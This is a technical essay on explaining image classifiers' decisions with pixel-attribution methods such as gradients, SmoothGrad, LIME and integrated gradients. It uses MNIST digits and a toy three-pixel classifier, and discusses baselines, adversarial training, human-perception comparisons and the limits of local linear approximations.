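This shift has the same effect on contributions as reversing ink and paper, because full ink has the value 0 after either change and the baseline becomes a page of solid ink. In the three-pixel example, subtracting 1 gives the gap a value of −1 and leaves its weight at −3, so the gap again contributes 3.

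Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the image, also gave different maps when the baseline was zero. It gave identical maps when the baseline was the darkest value in the dataset, because that value shifted with the images. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift that varied from pixel to pixel and made a hand-drawn cat appear in the contribution map of an MNIST digit. They limited this shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. Using the darkest value as the baseline did not remove the cat from the map.

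They describe these results as failures of the attribution methods. The cat example seems a little unfair, because anyone who knew about the shift could also apply it to the baseline and recover the original map. But preprocessing code often changes the zero point without anyone treating this as a choice of baseline. For example, after the code subtracts the average MNIST pixel value, zero represents a uniform dark grey. Every background pixel then contributes −0.1307 times its weight, so the contribution map shows speckle that a blank baseline would hide.

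### Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME

The plain gradient describes the classifier in the immediate surroundings of one image. Two popular alternatives fit a linear function over a wider neighbourhood.

SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, computes the gradient for each and averages the results. The noise usually comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ that the user picks. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that, with enough copies, this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier's score at x is the original classifier's average score over noisy versions of x. Some versions of SmoothGrad drop the signs and average only the sizes of the gradients, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed classifier.

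In the three-pixel example, the SmoothGrad weight of a is 4 times the fraction of noisy copies in which a + b falls below 1. At the full stroke with σ = 0.5, this happens in about 8% of copies, so the weight is 0.31 instead of 0. With σ = 0.2, it happens in about 1 copy in 5,000, and the weight is practically 0. SmoothGrad can reveal a saturated pixel's influence only if the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of the score.

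That much noise moves an MNIST image far from the original. The image has 784 pixels, so a noisy copy is typically about 28σ away. For σ = 0.2 the distance is 5.6, about the same as switching 31 pixels between blank and full ink. SmoothGrad maps tend to look cleaner than plain gradient maps, but they describe the classifier's average behavior over noisy images that it would not be used to read. They also share the properties of the method they average. Kindermans and colleagues found that their shift affected SmoothGrad when it was applied to contributions but not when it was applied to gradients.

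LIME doesn't need gradients at all. It hides random parts of the image, runs the classifier on each altered version and fits a linear function to the scores:

score ≈ constant + φ_1·z_1 + φ_2·z_2 + …

Here z_i is 1 if part i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and φ_i is the method's estimate of that part's importance. The parts are usually patches, because fitting a separate number for each of 784 pixels would take at least 785 altered images. Since φ_i describes the effect of showing a part rather than hiding it, it is closer to a contribution than to a weight.

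Suppose we start from the full stroke and hide pixels by making them blank. The score is 4 if either stroke pixel remains visible and 0 if neither does. If all the altered versions count equally, the best linear fit is 1 + 2·z_a + 2·z_b. This gives both stroke pixels credit, but it is off by 1 on every version, since no linear function can describe "either one is enough". LIME normally gives more weight to versions that are near the original, and the user defines "near". If that definition gives no weight to versions with both stroke pixels hidden, all the remaining scores are 4 and both stroke pixels get zero credit.

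| Method | Neighbourhood | Full stroke | Faint stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | immediate surroundings | (0, 0, −3) | (4, 4, −3) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | cloud of noisy copies | (0.31, 0.31, −3) | (2.86, 2.86, −3) |
| LIME, equal weighting | every combination of blanked pixels | (2, 2, 0) | (1.2, 1.2, 0) |

LIME assigns the stroke a larger weight when it is dark, while the gradient is larger when the stroke is faint. LIME assigns the gap zero weight in both images because blanking a blank pixel changes nothing. Testing whether ink in the gap would lower the score requires the gradient, SmoothGrad, or a version of LIME that replaces pixels with ink instead of blanking them.

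### Why different contribution methods can agree

Given how much these choices matter, a natural response is to list the properties that a good contribution method should have and see which methods are left. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study four such properties:

- Completeness: the contributions add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline.
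- Sensitivity: a pixel that never affects the score on any image gets zero.
- Linearity: if one function is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.
- Lipschitz continuity: if two functions differ by at most some amount on every image, their contributions differ by at most L times that amount, where L may depend on the image.

They prove that any method with all four properties stays close to gradient times input when the classifier is nearly linear. More exactly, for a smooth score function,

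contributions = weights × (image − baseline) + remainder

and the size of the remainder (the square root of its sum of squares) is at most L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of pixels and M is the greatest curvature of the function anywhere in the space of images.

If a function depends on only one pixel, then by sensitivity every other pixel contributes zero, and by completeness that pixel contributes the whole change in score. A linear function is a sum of such functions and a constant, so by linearity each pixel's contribution must be its weight times the change in the pixel. A smooth function equals its local linear approximation plus a curved part, and Lipschitz continuity limits the effect of the curved part.

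For a digit classifier with 784 pixels, the bound is 392·L·M, which is too loose to be informative unless the curvature is tiny. ReLU networks also aren't smooth, because their slopes jump wherever a unit switches on or off. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to them by rounding off the corners, but the closer the rounded function is to the original, the more sharply it curves there and the larger M becomes. In the three-pixel example, a complete method with a blank baseline must assign the pixels a total of 4 at the full stroke. Gradient times input assigns them 0, so the remainder is 4.

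Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and sensitivity too restrictive, and keep only linearity for the method they build. Their theorem still implies that two methods satisfying the same four properties must produce similar maps when the classifier is nearly linear between the baseline and the image, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that either map is faithful. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also suggest that known weaknesses of gradient times input, such as its tendency to trace edges, may carry over to the other methods.

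Methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement is expected because the methods use different baselines and neighbourhoods, and many lack one or more of the four properties. For example, plain gradients and SmoothGrad don't generally satisfy completeness.

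## Comparing the weights with how people recognise digits

Comparing a classifier's attribution map with what people point to can tell us about the classifier only if we know what people actually use to recognise digits and why the classifier's map might look different. Without that knowledge, we can't choose between two conflicting maps of the same digit by trusting the one that looks more like what a person would point to. Most people would probably trace the strokes if asked about a 3, but they might point to the gaps on the left if asked why it is not an 8.

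### Linear, ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers

Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 5s from 7s, and its weight maps are the simplest to compare. After ordinary training, the classifier used even weak correlations between pixels and labels, some of which may have arisen by chance in the training set. After adversarial training, it put weight on only a small number of strongly correlated pixels.

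The reason is easy to work out for a linear classifier. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. The most damaging change moves each pixel by ε in the direction that hurts, which costs the right answer

ε·(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_784|)

Each unit of weight therefore carries a penalty of ε, whichever pixel it goes to, and an average benefit equal to that pixel's correlation with the label. As a rough rule, a pixel is worth using only if its correlation is larger than ε, which was 0.2 in this experiment. Ordinary training has no such threshold, so even a very weakly correlated pixel gets some weight.

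According to the published table, the sizes of the weights added up to 41.08 after ordinary training and 13.69 after adversarial training. (The table should be read with caution. It gives the adversarially trained classifier 70.05% accuracy on test digits and 74.65% on the same digits after an attack, which is impossible, because an attacker can always leave a digit alone.)

In networks that classify all ten digits, ordinary training produces speckle and adversarial training produces edges. Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary network got 99.31% of test digits right, but only 29.45% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, and none when the limit was 0.3. An adversarially trained network got 97.37% right without an attack and 89.92% with the limit at 0.3. When Tsipras and colleagues followed the gradient much further, the ordinary network's altered digits looked like noisy copies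 of the originals, while the adversarially trained network's often looked like a different digit. So the speckle reflects a real sensitivity to patterns that people ignore, but it is less clear whether those patterns matter when the ordinary network classifies an unaltered digit.

### Measuring what people use

A hand-drawn outline of a digit is a poor substitute for evidence of how people recognise it. An outline leaves out the gaps, which can matter as much as the ink. It also treats every part of the stroke as equally important, whereas the left side matters most for telling a 3 from an 8 and the upper half for telling a 3 from a 5. Comparing maps with outlines also favours contribution maps for the wrong reason, because a contribution map of an MNIST digit shows the outline almost automatically, even when the network has only memorised shuffled labels.

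Psychologists have a better method, known as classification images, which *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) reviews. They add random noise to an image, ask an observer to choose between two categories, and repeat this many times. For 3s and 8s, the result would be

c = (average noise when the answer was 3) − (average noise when the answer was 8)

If bright noise in the left-hand gaps makes people answer 8, c is negative there. The method treats the observer as roughly linear, so c is an estimate of the observer's pixel weights. The link to gradients is in fact exact in one case. If the experimenter always starts from the same image and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, then with enough trials

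c = σ² × (gradient of the log-odds of answering 3)

where the odds come from how often the observer answers 3 across the noisy copies. This is close to what SmoothGrad computes for a classifier, so a fair comparison would put a person's classification image next to a smoothed weight map for 3 against 8.

The drawback of this method is that it needs many trials. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) used about 10 million trials for a classifier of two digits. For ten digits, the averages began to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images. A network can process 10,000 images in moments, but a person would need days.

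Another approach is to cover most of an image and record which visible parts allow people to answer correctly. This measures the effect of showing a part instead of hiding it, so the natural comparison is with LIME, not with pixel weights. The cover has to look different from the image's background. MNIST backgrounds are black, so a black cover over the left side of an 8 may make it look like a 3.

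Researchers can also ask people to rate images. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), people judged whether artificial images counted as digits. A model trained on their answers predicted the human scores with a rank correlation of 0.80. Ratings show whether people and classifiers respond to the same images in the same way, but not which pixels people used.

### Nine classifiers and thirty people

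*Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) reports the most thorough comparison of this kind for MNIST. Good classifiers nearly always agree with people about ordinary digits, so these digits are a weak test of whether the two work in the same way. Golan and colleagues therefore made images on which the classifiers disagreed with one another.

They compared nine models. Most were discriminative, which means they learn only to assign labels to images. Two were generative, which means they learn what images of each digit look like and classify a new image by how well it fits each digit.

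| Kind of model | Models | Rank in predicting people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | Analysis by Synthesis, with a separate network for each digit | 1 |
| Generative | Gaussian kernel density estimator, which compares an image with stored training images | 2 |
| Reconstruction | Capsule Network, judged by how well it can redraw the image as each digit | 3 |
| Adversarially trained | Network trained with a limit on the overall size of the change | 4 |
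| Adversarially trained | Network trained with a limit on the change to each pixel | in the lower group |
| Ordinary feedforward | Small VGG network, and a version also trained on non-digits | in the lower group |
| Recurrent | Capsule Network with its usual output, and a predictive coding network | in the lower group |

To make an image that model A would call a 7 and model B would call a 3, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase

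min{P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7)}

This score is close to 1 only if each model is confident that its own digit is present and the other model's digit is absent. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75. They gave each digit its own probability instead of using softmax, so a model could also give a high probability to two digits or to none.

Golan and colleagues chose 20 images for each of the 36 possible pairs of the nine models, 720 in all, and added 100 ordinary MNIST test digits. Thirty people each rated all 820 images. For each image, they used a five-point scale from 0% to 100% to judge how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, and they could give high ratings to several digits or to none. A model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings, averaged over the thirty people.

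Analysis by Synthesis had the highest average correlation, and the five models in the lower group did significantly worse than the top four. But all nine models predicted each person's ratings significantly less well than the average of everyone else's ratings did.

When two ordinary discriminative models disagreed about an image, it usually looked meaningless to people, even when one model classified it as a 7 with high confidence and the other as a 3. When a discriminative model disagreed with a generative one, the image almost always looked like the generative model's digit. Golan and colleagues tested several other explanations for this gap, but it remained when they trained on non-digits, trained a separate discriminative network for each digit, or used features from a network trained on photographs. Analysis by Synthesis also kept its advantage when they started from real digits instead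 of noise.

The ranking depends on the mix of images. On the 100 ordinary test digits, both generative models predicted people's ratings less well than the discriminative models did. The generative models' overall lead therefore comes from the strange images, which made up 88% of the test. A second experiment, on small photographs, gave a partly similar result. A model trained both discriminatively and generatively came first, followed by the adversarially trained networks, and the kernel density estimator came last.

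Golan and colleagues found that ordinary networks can classify an image as a digit with high confidence because of patterns that mean nothing to people. This makes it more believable that a classifier with an odd-looking weight map really does use odd patterns. The evidence is indirect, because the study did not examine pixel weights and its images, built from noise to make two models disagree, are very different from handwritten digits. A network could respond to strange patterns in strange images and still use familiar strokes for ordinary digits.

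### Templates that look like digits

Borji and Lin's results seem to support the opposite conclusion. They trained a small convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, had it classify a million images of pure noise, and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. People could easily recognise the averages, or templates, for 0 to 7. The network labelled most of the noise as 8. When given the ten templates as inputs, it classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it called a 2.

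Borji and Lin did the same with logistic regression, a linear classifier that reached 92.46% accuracy. Its templates did not look like digits, and neither did those of a fully connected network or a recurrent one. They suggest that convolutional networks may extract features the way human vision does.

Their own figures are a reason to doubt this. They used each set of ten pictures as a classifier by multiplying each picture pixel by pixel with a test digit and choosing the picture with the largest total.

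| Ten pictures used as a classifier | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|
| Noise templates from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise templates from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of logistic regression | 83.8% |

Looking like a digit is clearly different from being useful for classifying digits. The templates that people could recognise were the least accurate classifiers. The network gets 99.2% of digits right, so its templates contain very little of what it does. The average digits look more like digits than any weight map could, but they were less accurate than the logistic regression weights.

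The noise method can also be rough. A linear classifier has true weights to compare with, and in the logistic regression rows, replacing them with the noise templates reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 47.6%. The convolutional network's templates also describe its behaviour on noise, which has no black background or pen stroke, so they may not be a good guide to the slopes at a real digit.

### Cues that a person would not mark

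Researchers can find out which cues a network uses by making it small enough to inspect. They can often remove well over 95% of the weights of an MNIST network with little loss of accuracy, and then draw every remaining connection in a diagram. In one such network, with no convolutions, most of the hidden units rule digits out. Some respond to ink in the middle of the image or at its extreme edges, which counts against a 0. The score for 7 depends heavily on the top few rows being blank.

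Strange as it seems, blank rows can help identify a 7 because MNIST digits are centred by their centre of gravity. Take a schematic 7 with strokes one pixel thick, a top bar 12 pixels wide and a total height of 20. The bar raises its centre of gravity to only about 6.6 rows below its top edge, so centring shifts the digit down to fill roughly rows 8 to 27 of the 28. A plain vertical 1 of the same height has its centre of gravity halfway down and fills rows 5 to 24. Ink in rows 25 to 27 is therefore good evidence against a 1, as is ink in rows 5 to 7 against a 7.

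The same thing happens horizontally. Most of the ink in a 3 is on the right, so centring moves the digit left, away from the right-hand edge, while the tail of a 2 can reach further right. The small network uses ink far to the right as evidence against a 3, whatever the shape of the stroke.

A person would mark none of these places, but the classifier isn't making a mistake by using them. The same process produced the training and test images, so the cue appears in both, and training favours any cue that lowers the error. Using the cue would become a fault if the classifier were applied to digits centred in another way, such as by the middle of the box around them. A network with convolutions and more layers may need such simple cues less.

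The small network's score for 2 is −2.39 for every image, and it classifies an image as a 2 when all the other scores are lower than that. The weight map for the 2 score is therefore blank, even though the network can recognise 2s. The network's answer depends on the differences between scores, so someone who compared this single map with a drawing of a 2 would wrongly conclude that the network had a serious fault.

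### Noisy maps of sensible classifiers

A map can also look wrong when the classifier relies on evidence that people would recognise. For example, the classifier that gives weights of 10 and −9 to two identical neighbouring pixels could be scoring the darkness of a stroke that anyone would point to, yet its map shows a large positive weight beside a large negative one. Both weights are correct slopes, but they mostly describe how the score would change if the two pixels differed, which never happens in the data.

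In *Tapping Into the Black Box*, Satkiewicz (2025) argues that ordinary large networks rely on patterns people would recognise, but that noise in the gradient hides them. He attributes the noise to the hard switching of ReLU units. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each unit by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. A unit that is barely off therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, though a tiny change in the image can turn it on and restore its contribution.

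His remedy, called an excitation pullback, leaves the network's scores alone and changes only the backward calculation. If z is the total input to a unit, he replaces the 1 or 0 with

1 / (1 + exp(−z/0.3))

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In the three-pixel classifier of the previous section, the hidden unit has z = −1 at the full stroke, so the multiplier is 0.034 instead of 0, and each stroke pixel gets a weight of 0.14 instead of 0. At the faint stroke, z = 0.4 and the weight falls from 4 to 3.17. The method therefore gives back a little weight to saturated pixels, much as SmoothGrad does, without needing any noisy copies.

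Satkiewicz tried this on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The maps showed clear features of the objects. When he changed a photograph in ten small steps along the map for another class, features of that class appeared. They were barely visible when he used plain gradients instead. Values from about 0.15 to 0.5 worked well in place of the constant 0.3.

Readers of the paper objected that striking maps have misled people before, citing tests in which maps looked the same after the network had lost what it had learned. In defence, Satkiewicz supposes that the set of strongly active routes through a network settles early in training, and that the network then behaves approximately like a linear model applied to a fixed transformation of the image. If so, the softened map would show that underlying model, with the flickering of individual units averaged out.

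This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the first paper tests it mainly by checking whether the maps look more natural to people, which assumes what is in dispute. Softening also brings in units that were off for the image, so some of the added clarity could come from patterns that the network has learned but did not use for that image. If the constant were very large, every unit would get the same multiplier and the map would be identical for every image.

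A later version of the work, *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025), adds a comparison of ordinary and softened gradients in four attribution procedures, using 1,000 photographs, three networks and five measures. The softened gradients did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in seven, and the other seven were unclear. They did better in all 12 comparisons on infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the image. Results on two other measures of faithfulness were mixed. For ResNet50, softening raised one of them from 0.24 to 0.39 for plain gradients but lowered it slightly for SmoothGrad.

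These results are better evidence than the pictures, and they make it harder to dismiss the idea that gradient noise hides something real. Neither paper used MNIST, so the question remains open for digits. Satkiewicz and colleagues also note that the unsoftened version is identical to the gradient in a ReLU network, so the softening accounts for the whole improvement there. None of their measures repeats the shuffled-label test needed to address the objection. A network that had memorised random labels should not produce clear softened maps. If it did, their clarity would have to come from something other than useful knowledge about digits.

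### Why adversarial training makes maps look more human

The effect of adversarial training on the two identical pixels suggests that adversarially trained networks show less than some people claim. They take these networks as proof that gradients are a good method and that ordinary networks are to blame for the speckle. The damage an attacker can do to a linear score depends on how the attack is limited. If each pixel may change by up to ε, the maximum damage is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the overall distance is limited to ε, the maximum is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

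| Weights on two identical pixels | Sum of sizes | Square root of sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (10, −9) | 19 | 13.45 |

All three classifiers give the same answers on real images, but (10, −9) is at least 13 times as vulnerable as the others. Adversarial training eliminates (10, −9), so neighbouring pixels no longer have weights of opposite sign. This makes the map much easier to read, although the classifier still uses the same evidence on real images.

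Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, extend this idea to deep networks. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images, which mathematicians call a manifold. Some small changes stay within it, such as making a stroke slightly longer, and others leave it, such as adding speckle. A gradient can be split into a part along the manifold and a part pointing off it, and a penalty on large gradients splits in the same way:

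training cost = classification error + λ·(size of the part along)² + λ·(size of the part off)²

The network needs the part along the manifold to tell digits apart, so shrinking it raises the error. It can shrink the part pointing off the manifold with almost no increase in error. Robust training therefore removes mostly the off-manifold part, and what remains looks like a change that could happen to a real image.

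Their experiments with small photographs fit this account. As robust training got stronger, the networks became less sensitive to off-manifold changes, while their sensitivity to changes along the manifold stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, both sensitivities fell, and accuracy fell steeply. The experiments also compared the gradients with the changes that were most natural according to a separate image-generating model. The resemblance was greatest at a middle level of robustness and declined after that, so making a network more robust doesn't always make its maps look more human.

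Srinivas and colleagues added a letter A to MNIST images as an irrelevant object. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training widened the gap considerably. They also note that plain MNIST has no irrelevant object, since the whole digit is informative and the background is blank. So even the best possible classifier's gradient can't be expected to pick out a distinct part of the image.

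They go too far in claiming that the best classifier's gradient always falls on the informative part of an image, and that a linear model must give zero weight to any input uncorrelated with the label. The suppressor pixel b is a counterexample to both claims, because it contains only noise but the score a − b is always 1 for a 3 and −1 for an 8. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε shifts this score by at most 2ε, so the classifier still gets every image right if ε is below 0.5. A classifier that uses only pixel a fails whenever the noise is large. Adversarial training would therefore probably keep a large weight on b. The rule of thumb that compares each pixel's correlation with ε doesn't predict this either, because it treats each pixel separately.

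Some features of the maps come from the type of attack used in training. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied why these maps tend to be sparse, with most weights close to zero. They proved, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training, that limiting each pixel's change acts as a penalty on the average sum of the weights' sizes. Such penalties are known to push small weights to zero. In their experiments with photographs, stronger attacks with this per-pixel limit produced sparser maps. When the limit was on overall distance instead, an additional measure, Hoyer sparsity, did not rise with attack strength.

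A sparse map of a 3 could therefore look clean partly because of the attack the trainer chose. In Golan and colleagues' ranking of how well networks predicted people's ratings, the network trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, which should have sparse maps, was in the lower group. The one trained with a limit on overall distance came fourth. The ranking had only one network of each type, but it suggests that a network with a clean map won't necessarily give human-like answers.

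*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training made saliency maps sharper but sometimes brittle, and that also smoothing the network's internal features made them more coherent. Participants in a human study found the resulting explanations more sufficient and more trustworthy. Their approval is evidence that the maps are plausible, but it can't show that they are faithful. A clear map of a retrained network also isn't direct evidence of what the original network used.

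A speckled map of a 3 could therefore come from a classifier that relies on distance from the edge of the frame, or equally from one that relies on the strokes but whose large weights on differences between neighbouring pixels have little effect on its output. Changing the image can distinguish the two, while studying the map more closely or comparing it with more people's drawings can't. If a classifier tells 7s from 1s by how far down the ink reaches, moving a 7 up by three rows should make the classifier more likely to label it a 1, though a person would still read it as a 7.

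## Testing how far the linear approximation holds

A pixel weight describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change to that pixel, but moving a 7 up by three rows changes dozens of pixels, many from blank to full ink or back. Whether the weights can predict the effect of a real edit like this depends on how much they vary between the original image and the edited one, which we can measure.

### Linear regions

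A ReLU network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds as long as none of its units switches on or off, so every class score is exactly a linear function plus a constant. A linear region is a set of images that share the same pattern of on and off units. Within a region, the local linear approximation is exact and every image has the same weight map.

*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) draws such maps for four MNIST networks. Each network has ten outputs, so a single image of a 4 gave 40 maps. The maps from the more complex networks seemed more sharply concentrated on the relevant parts. Each map describes its network exactly, but only inside the region that contains this 4, and the map doesn't show how large that region is.

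Fortunately, the distance to the edge of a region is easy to calculate. Inside the region, a unit's total input z is itself a linear function of the pixels, so the unit switches along a flat surface where z = 0. The distance from the image to that surface is

distance = |z| / (length of the gradient of z)

where the length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. The smallest of these distances over all units is the distance to the nearest boundary. For the three-pixel classifier at the faint stroke (0.3, 0.3, 0), the hidden unit's total is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 and its gradient is (−1, −1, 0), which has length 1.41. The boundary is therefore 0.28 away, and raising both stroke pixels by 0.2 reaches it.

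### How small the regions are

In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) calculated this distance for all 10,000 MNIST test digits, using a fully connected network with 98% accuracy. The median was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. No two test digits were in the same region.

If pixels run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 0.0039, so the nearest boundary is usually closer than the smallest change an image file can record. But reaching it within such a short distance requires changing many pixels together. In Lee and colleagues' figures, changing only the most sensitive pixel by 0.0053, a little over one grey level, is enough to cross a boundary for the median digit.

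Real edits are far larger than the median distance to a boundary. Erasing 20 fully inked pixels of a stroke moves the image by √20, or about 4.5, which is roughly 7,500 times that distance.

Larger networks have smaller regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected networks of several sizes on MNIST and found that the average distance from an image to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of hidden units. For a network with 192 units, this is between 0.002 and 0.008. The distances for individual images spanned many orders of magnitude. They also counted about 40,000 regions in a square part of the plane through images of a 0, a 1 and a 2.

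A proof that a network is linear in some ball around an image is of little use unless it gives the ball's radius. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues keep only the units that contribute most to a network's response, prove that the reduced network is locally linear, and use its gradient as an attribution map. But an ordinary ReLU network also has such a ball around almost every image. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) uses a stated radius and gives an upper limit of 2^C on the number of linear regions inside the ball, where C is the number of units that might switch on or off there. If C is 0, the approximation is exact throughout the ball, but if C is 20, the limit is above a million and we learn very little from it.

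#### Training for larger regions

Training can enlarge the regions. Lee and colleagues added a penalty that shrinks each unit's gradient and pushes its total input away from zero. Both changes increase the distance in the formula above.

| Network | Accuracy | Median distance | Largest distance | Regions containing the 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
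| With the penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.107 | 9,986 |
| With a stronger setting | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

This is a big improvement, and it lowers accuracy by at most one point, but the best median is still about 150 times smaller than the 20-pixel erasure. The penalty helped much less with photographs. In a deeper network, it reduced the typical change in the gradient between an image and its close neighbours by only 6%.

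Adversarial training aims to keep the score from changing much, whereas Lee and colleagues wanted to keep the slopes from changing. If the slopes are large but constant, the linear approximation is excellent, yet the classifier is easy to fool.

### What happens beyond the boundary

It would be wrong to conclude that weights are useless beyond 0.0006. When one unit out of hundreds switches, the slopes may change very little. For a network with one hidden layer, we can write the error down exactly. Suppose a change to the image switches some units. For each of them, let v be the weight that connects the unit to the score, and let r be how far past zero the unit's total ends up. Then

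actual score − predicted score = sum of v·r over the units that switched

The approximation differs from a unit's actual output by r whenever the unit has switched on or off. If the unit has switched off, it outputs zero and the approximation gives −r; if it has switched on, it outputs r and the approximation gives zero.

The error is therefore zero at the boundary and grows gradually from there. Errors from units with positive v and units with negative v also partly cancel. The three-pixel classifier has only one hidden unit, with v = −4, so no other unit can cancel its error.

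In real networks the errors could cancel or build up. Hanin and Rolnick found that a straight line through the origin and an MNIST digit passes through about as many regions as the network has units, so a large edit may switch a large share of the units. Sarpong and Commey describe an unfavourable case called gradient shattering, in which a deep network's slopes at different images are almost unrelated, like white noise. Shattering gets worse with depth and may be another source of speckle in weight maps. We can't tell from the size of a region whether the errors cancel or build up, so we have to measure the error itself.

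### A test of the approximation

The test compares the predicted and actual effects of the edits that matter for the later analysis:

1. Choose the edits, such as erasing the left side of an 8, and the output to study, such as the score for 3 minus the score for 8.
2. Fix the largest acceptable error before running anything.
3. Write each edit as a list d of pixel changes, and apply it at a range of sizes t·d, with t going from nearly 0 up to 1.
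4. At each size, plot the predicted change in the output, t·(w·d), against the actual change, f(x + t·d) − f(x).
5. Report the error at full size and the value of t at which the error first passes the limit, separately for each kind of edit and over many images.

If the later analysis is about which label the classifier chooses, the error limit should be well below the gap between the two highest scores, because an error as large as the gap could change which label scores highest.

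Lee and colleagues prove that linear regions are convex, so a straight line between two images in the same region stays in that region. If every unit is in the same state before and after the full edit, the approximation is exact at every size in between, and those sizes don't need checking. If some units have switched, the intermediate sizes are worth checking, because the error can be small at full size but larger halfway.

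To test the approximation on the three-pixel classifier, we start from the faint stroke (0.3, 0.3, 0), where the score is 2.4 and the weights are (4, 4, −3), and raise both stroke pixels by t. The predicted score is 2.4 + 8t, but the actual score stops rising at 4.

| t | Predicted score | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 4 | 1.6 |
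| 0.7 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The prediction is exact up to t = 0.2, where the hidden unit switches off. If we allowed an error of up to 0.5, the approximation would hold until t = 0.26. The full edit, t = 0.7, takes both pixels to full ink. At that point, the predicted rise in the score is 5.6, but the true rise is 1.6.

The result applies only to this edit. From the same starting image, the same weights exactly predict the effect of erasing the stroke completely or filling the gap with ink. The error also depends on which output the weights predict. With the score for 8 from the earlier example, the difference between the scores for 3 and 8 is 2 − 6c, which is linear everywhere. Saturation distorts both scores equally, so it cancels in the difference. Weights that badly mispredict the score for 3 may therefore still be good enough to explain why the classifier chose 3 over 8.

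#### Summarising the error in one number

Infidelity, the measure that Satkiewicz and colleagues used for their softened gradients, condenses this test. It is

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

over random edits from some chosen distribution. The distribution does most of the work. Adding slight noise to every pixel tests something quite different from deleting patches, so an infidelity score means little without a description of the edits behind it.

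Infidelity can also help explain why the weights failed. Sarpong and Commey give the formula for the weights that minimise it, which are a least-squares fit of the changes in score to the changes in pixels. If these weights do well where the gradient did badly, the score is roughly linear at that scale and the gradient has the wrong slope. If they also do badly, no single set of weights can describe how those edits change the score.

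The three-pixel classifier falls in between. If all values of t from 0 to 0.7 are equally likely, the best straight line rises by 3.3 per unit of t, while the gradient predicts 8. The largest error falls from 4 with the gradient to 0.93 with the fitted line. But the fitted line, unlike the gradient, is wrong even for small edits. At t = 0.2, it predicts a rise of 0.67, while the true rise is 1.6.

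### Saturation

Saturation can make the approximation fail in the other direction, by hiding an effect. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with a single input and the function

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

Going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the output by 0.993. But the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the input seems hardly to matter, whether judged by its weight or its contribution. The slope at x = 0 is 5, which would predict a rise of 5, so it is no better a guide to the whole change.

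Suppose x is the darkness of a stroke that the classifier uses. The test would show an almost flat predicted line and an actual curve that stays near it for small reductions in ink, then drops steeply as the stroke disappears. If the classifier ignored the stroke, both the line and the curve would be flat all the way to blank. The weight map alone can't distinguish these cases because it gives a nearly flat prediction in both.

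Explaining the log-odds or a difference between scores avoids softmax saturation, but inactive hidden units can still mask an effect.

### Integrated gradients

Since the approximation is accurate for small steps, we can get from the baseline to the image in many small steps and use fresh weights at each one. Split the path into K equal steps. On each step, the change in score is approximately

w_1·(x_1 − x′_1)/K + w_2·(x_2 − x′_2)/K + …

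where x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and the weights w are those of the image at that point on the path. Adding up all K steps and collecting the terms for each pixel gives

contribution of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of w_i along the path)

This method is called integrated gradients. As the steps get smaller, the errors vanish and the contributions add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. If they don't add up to this difference, there were too few steps. Sarpong and Commey report that people normally use between 20 and 300 steps.

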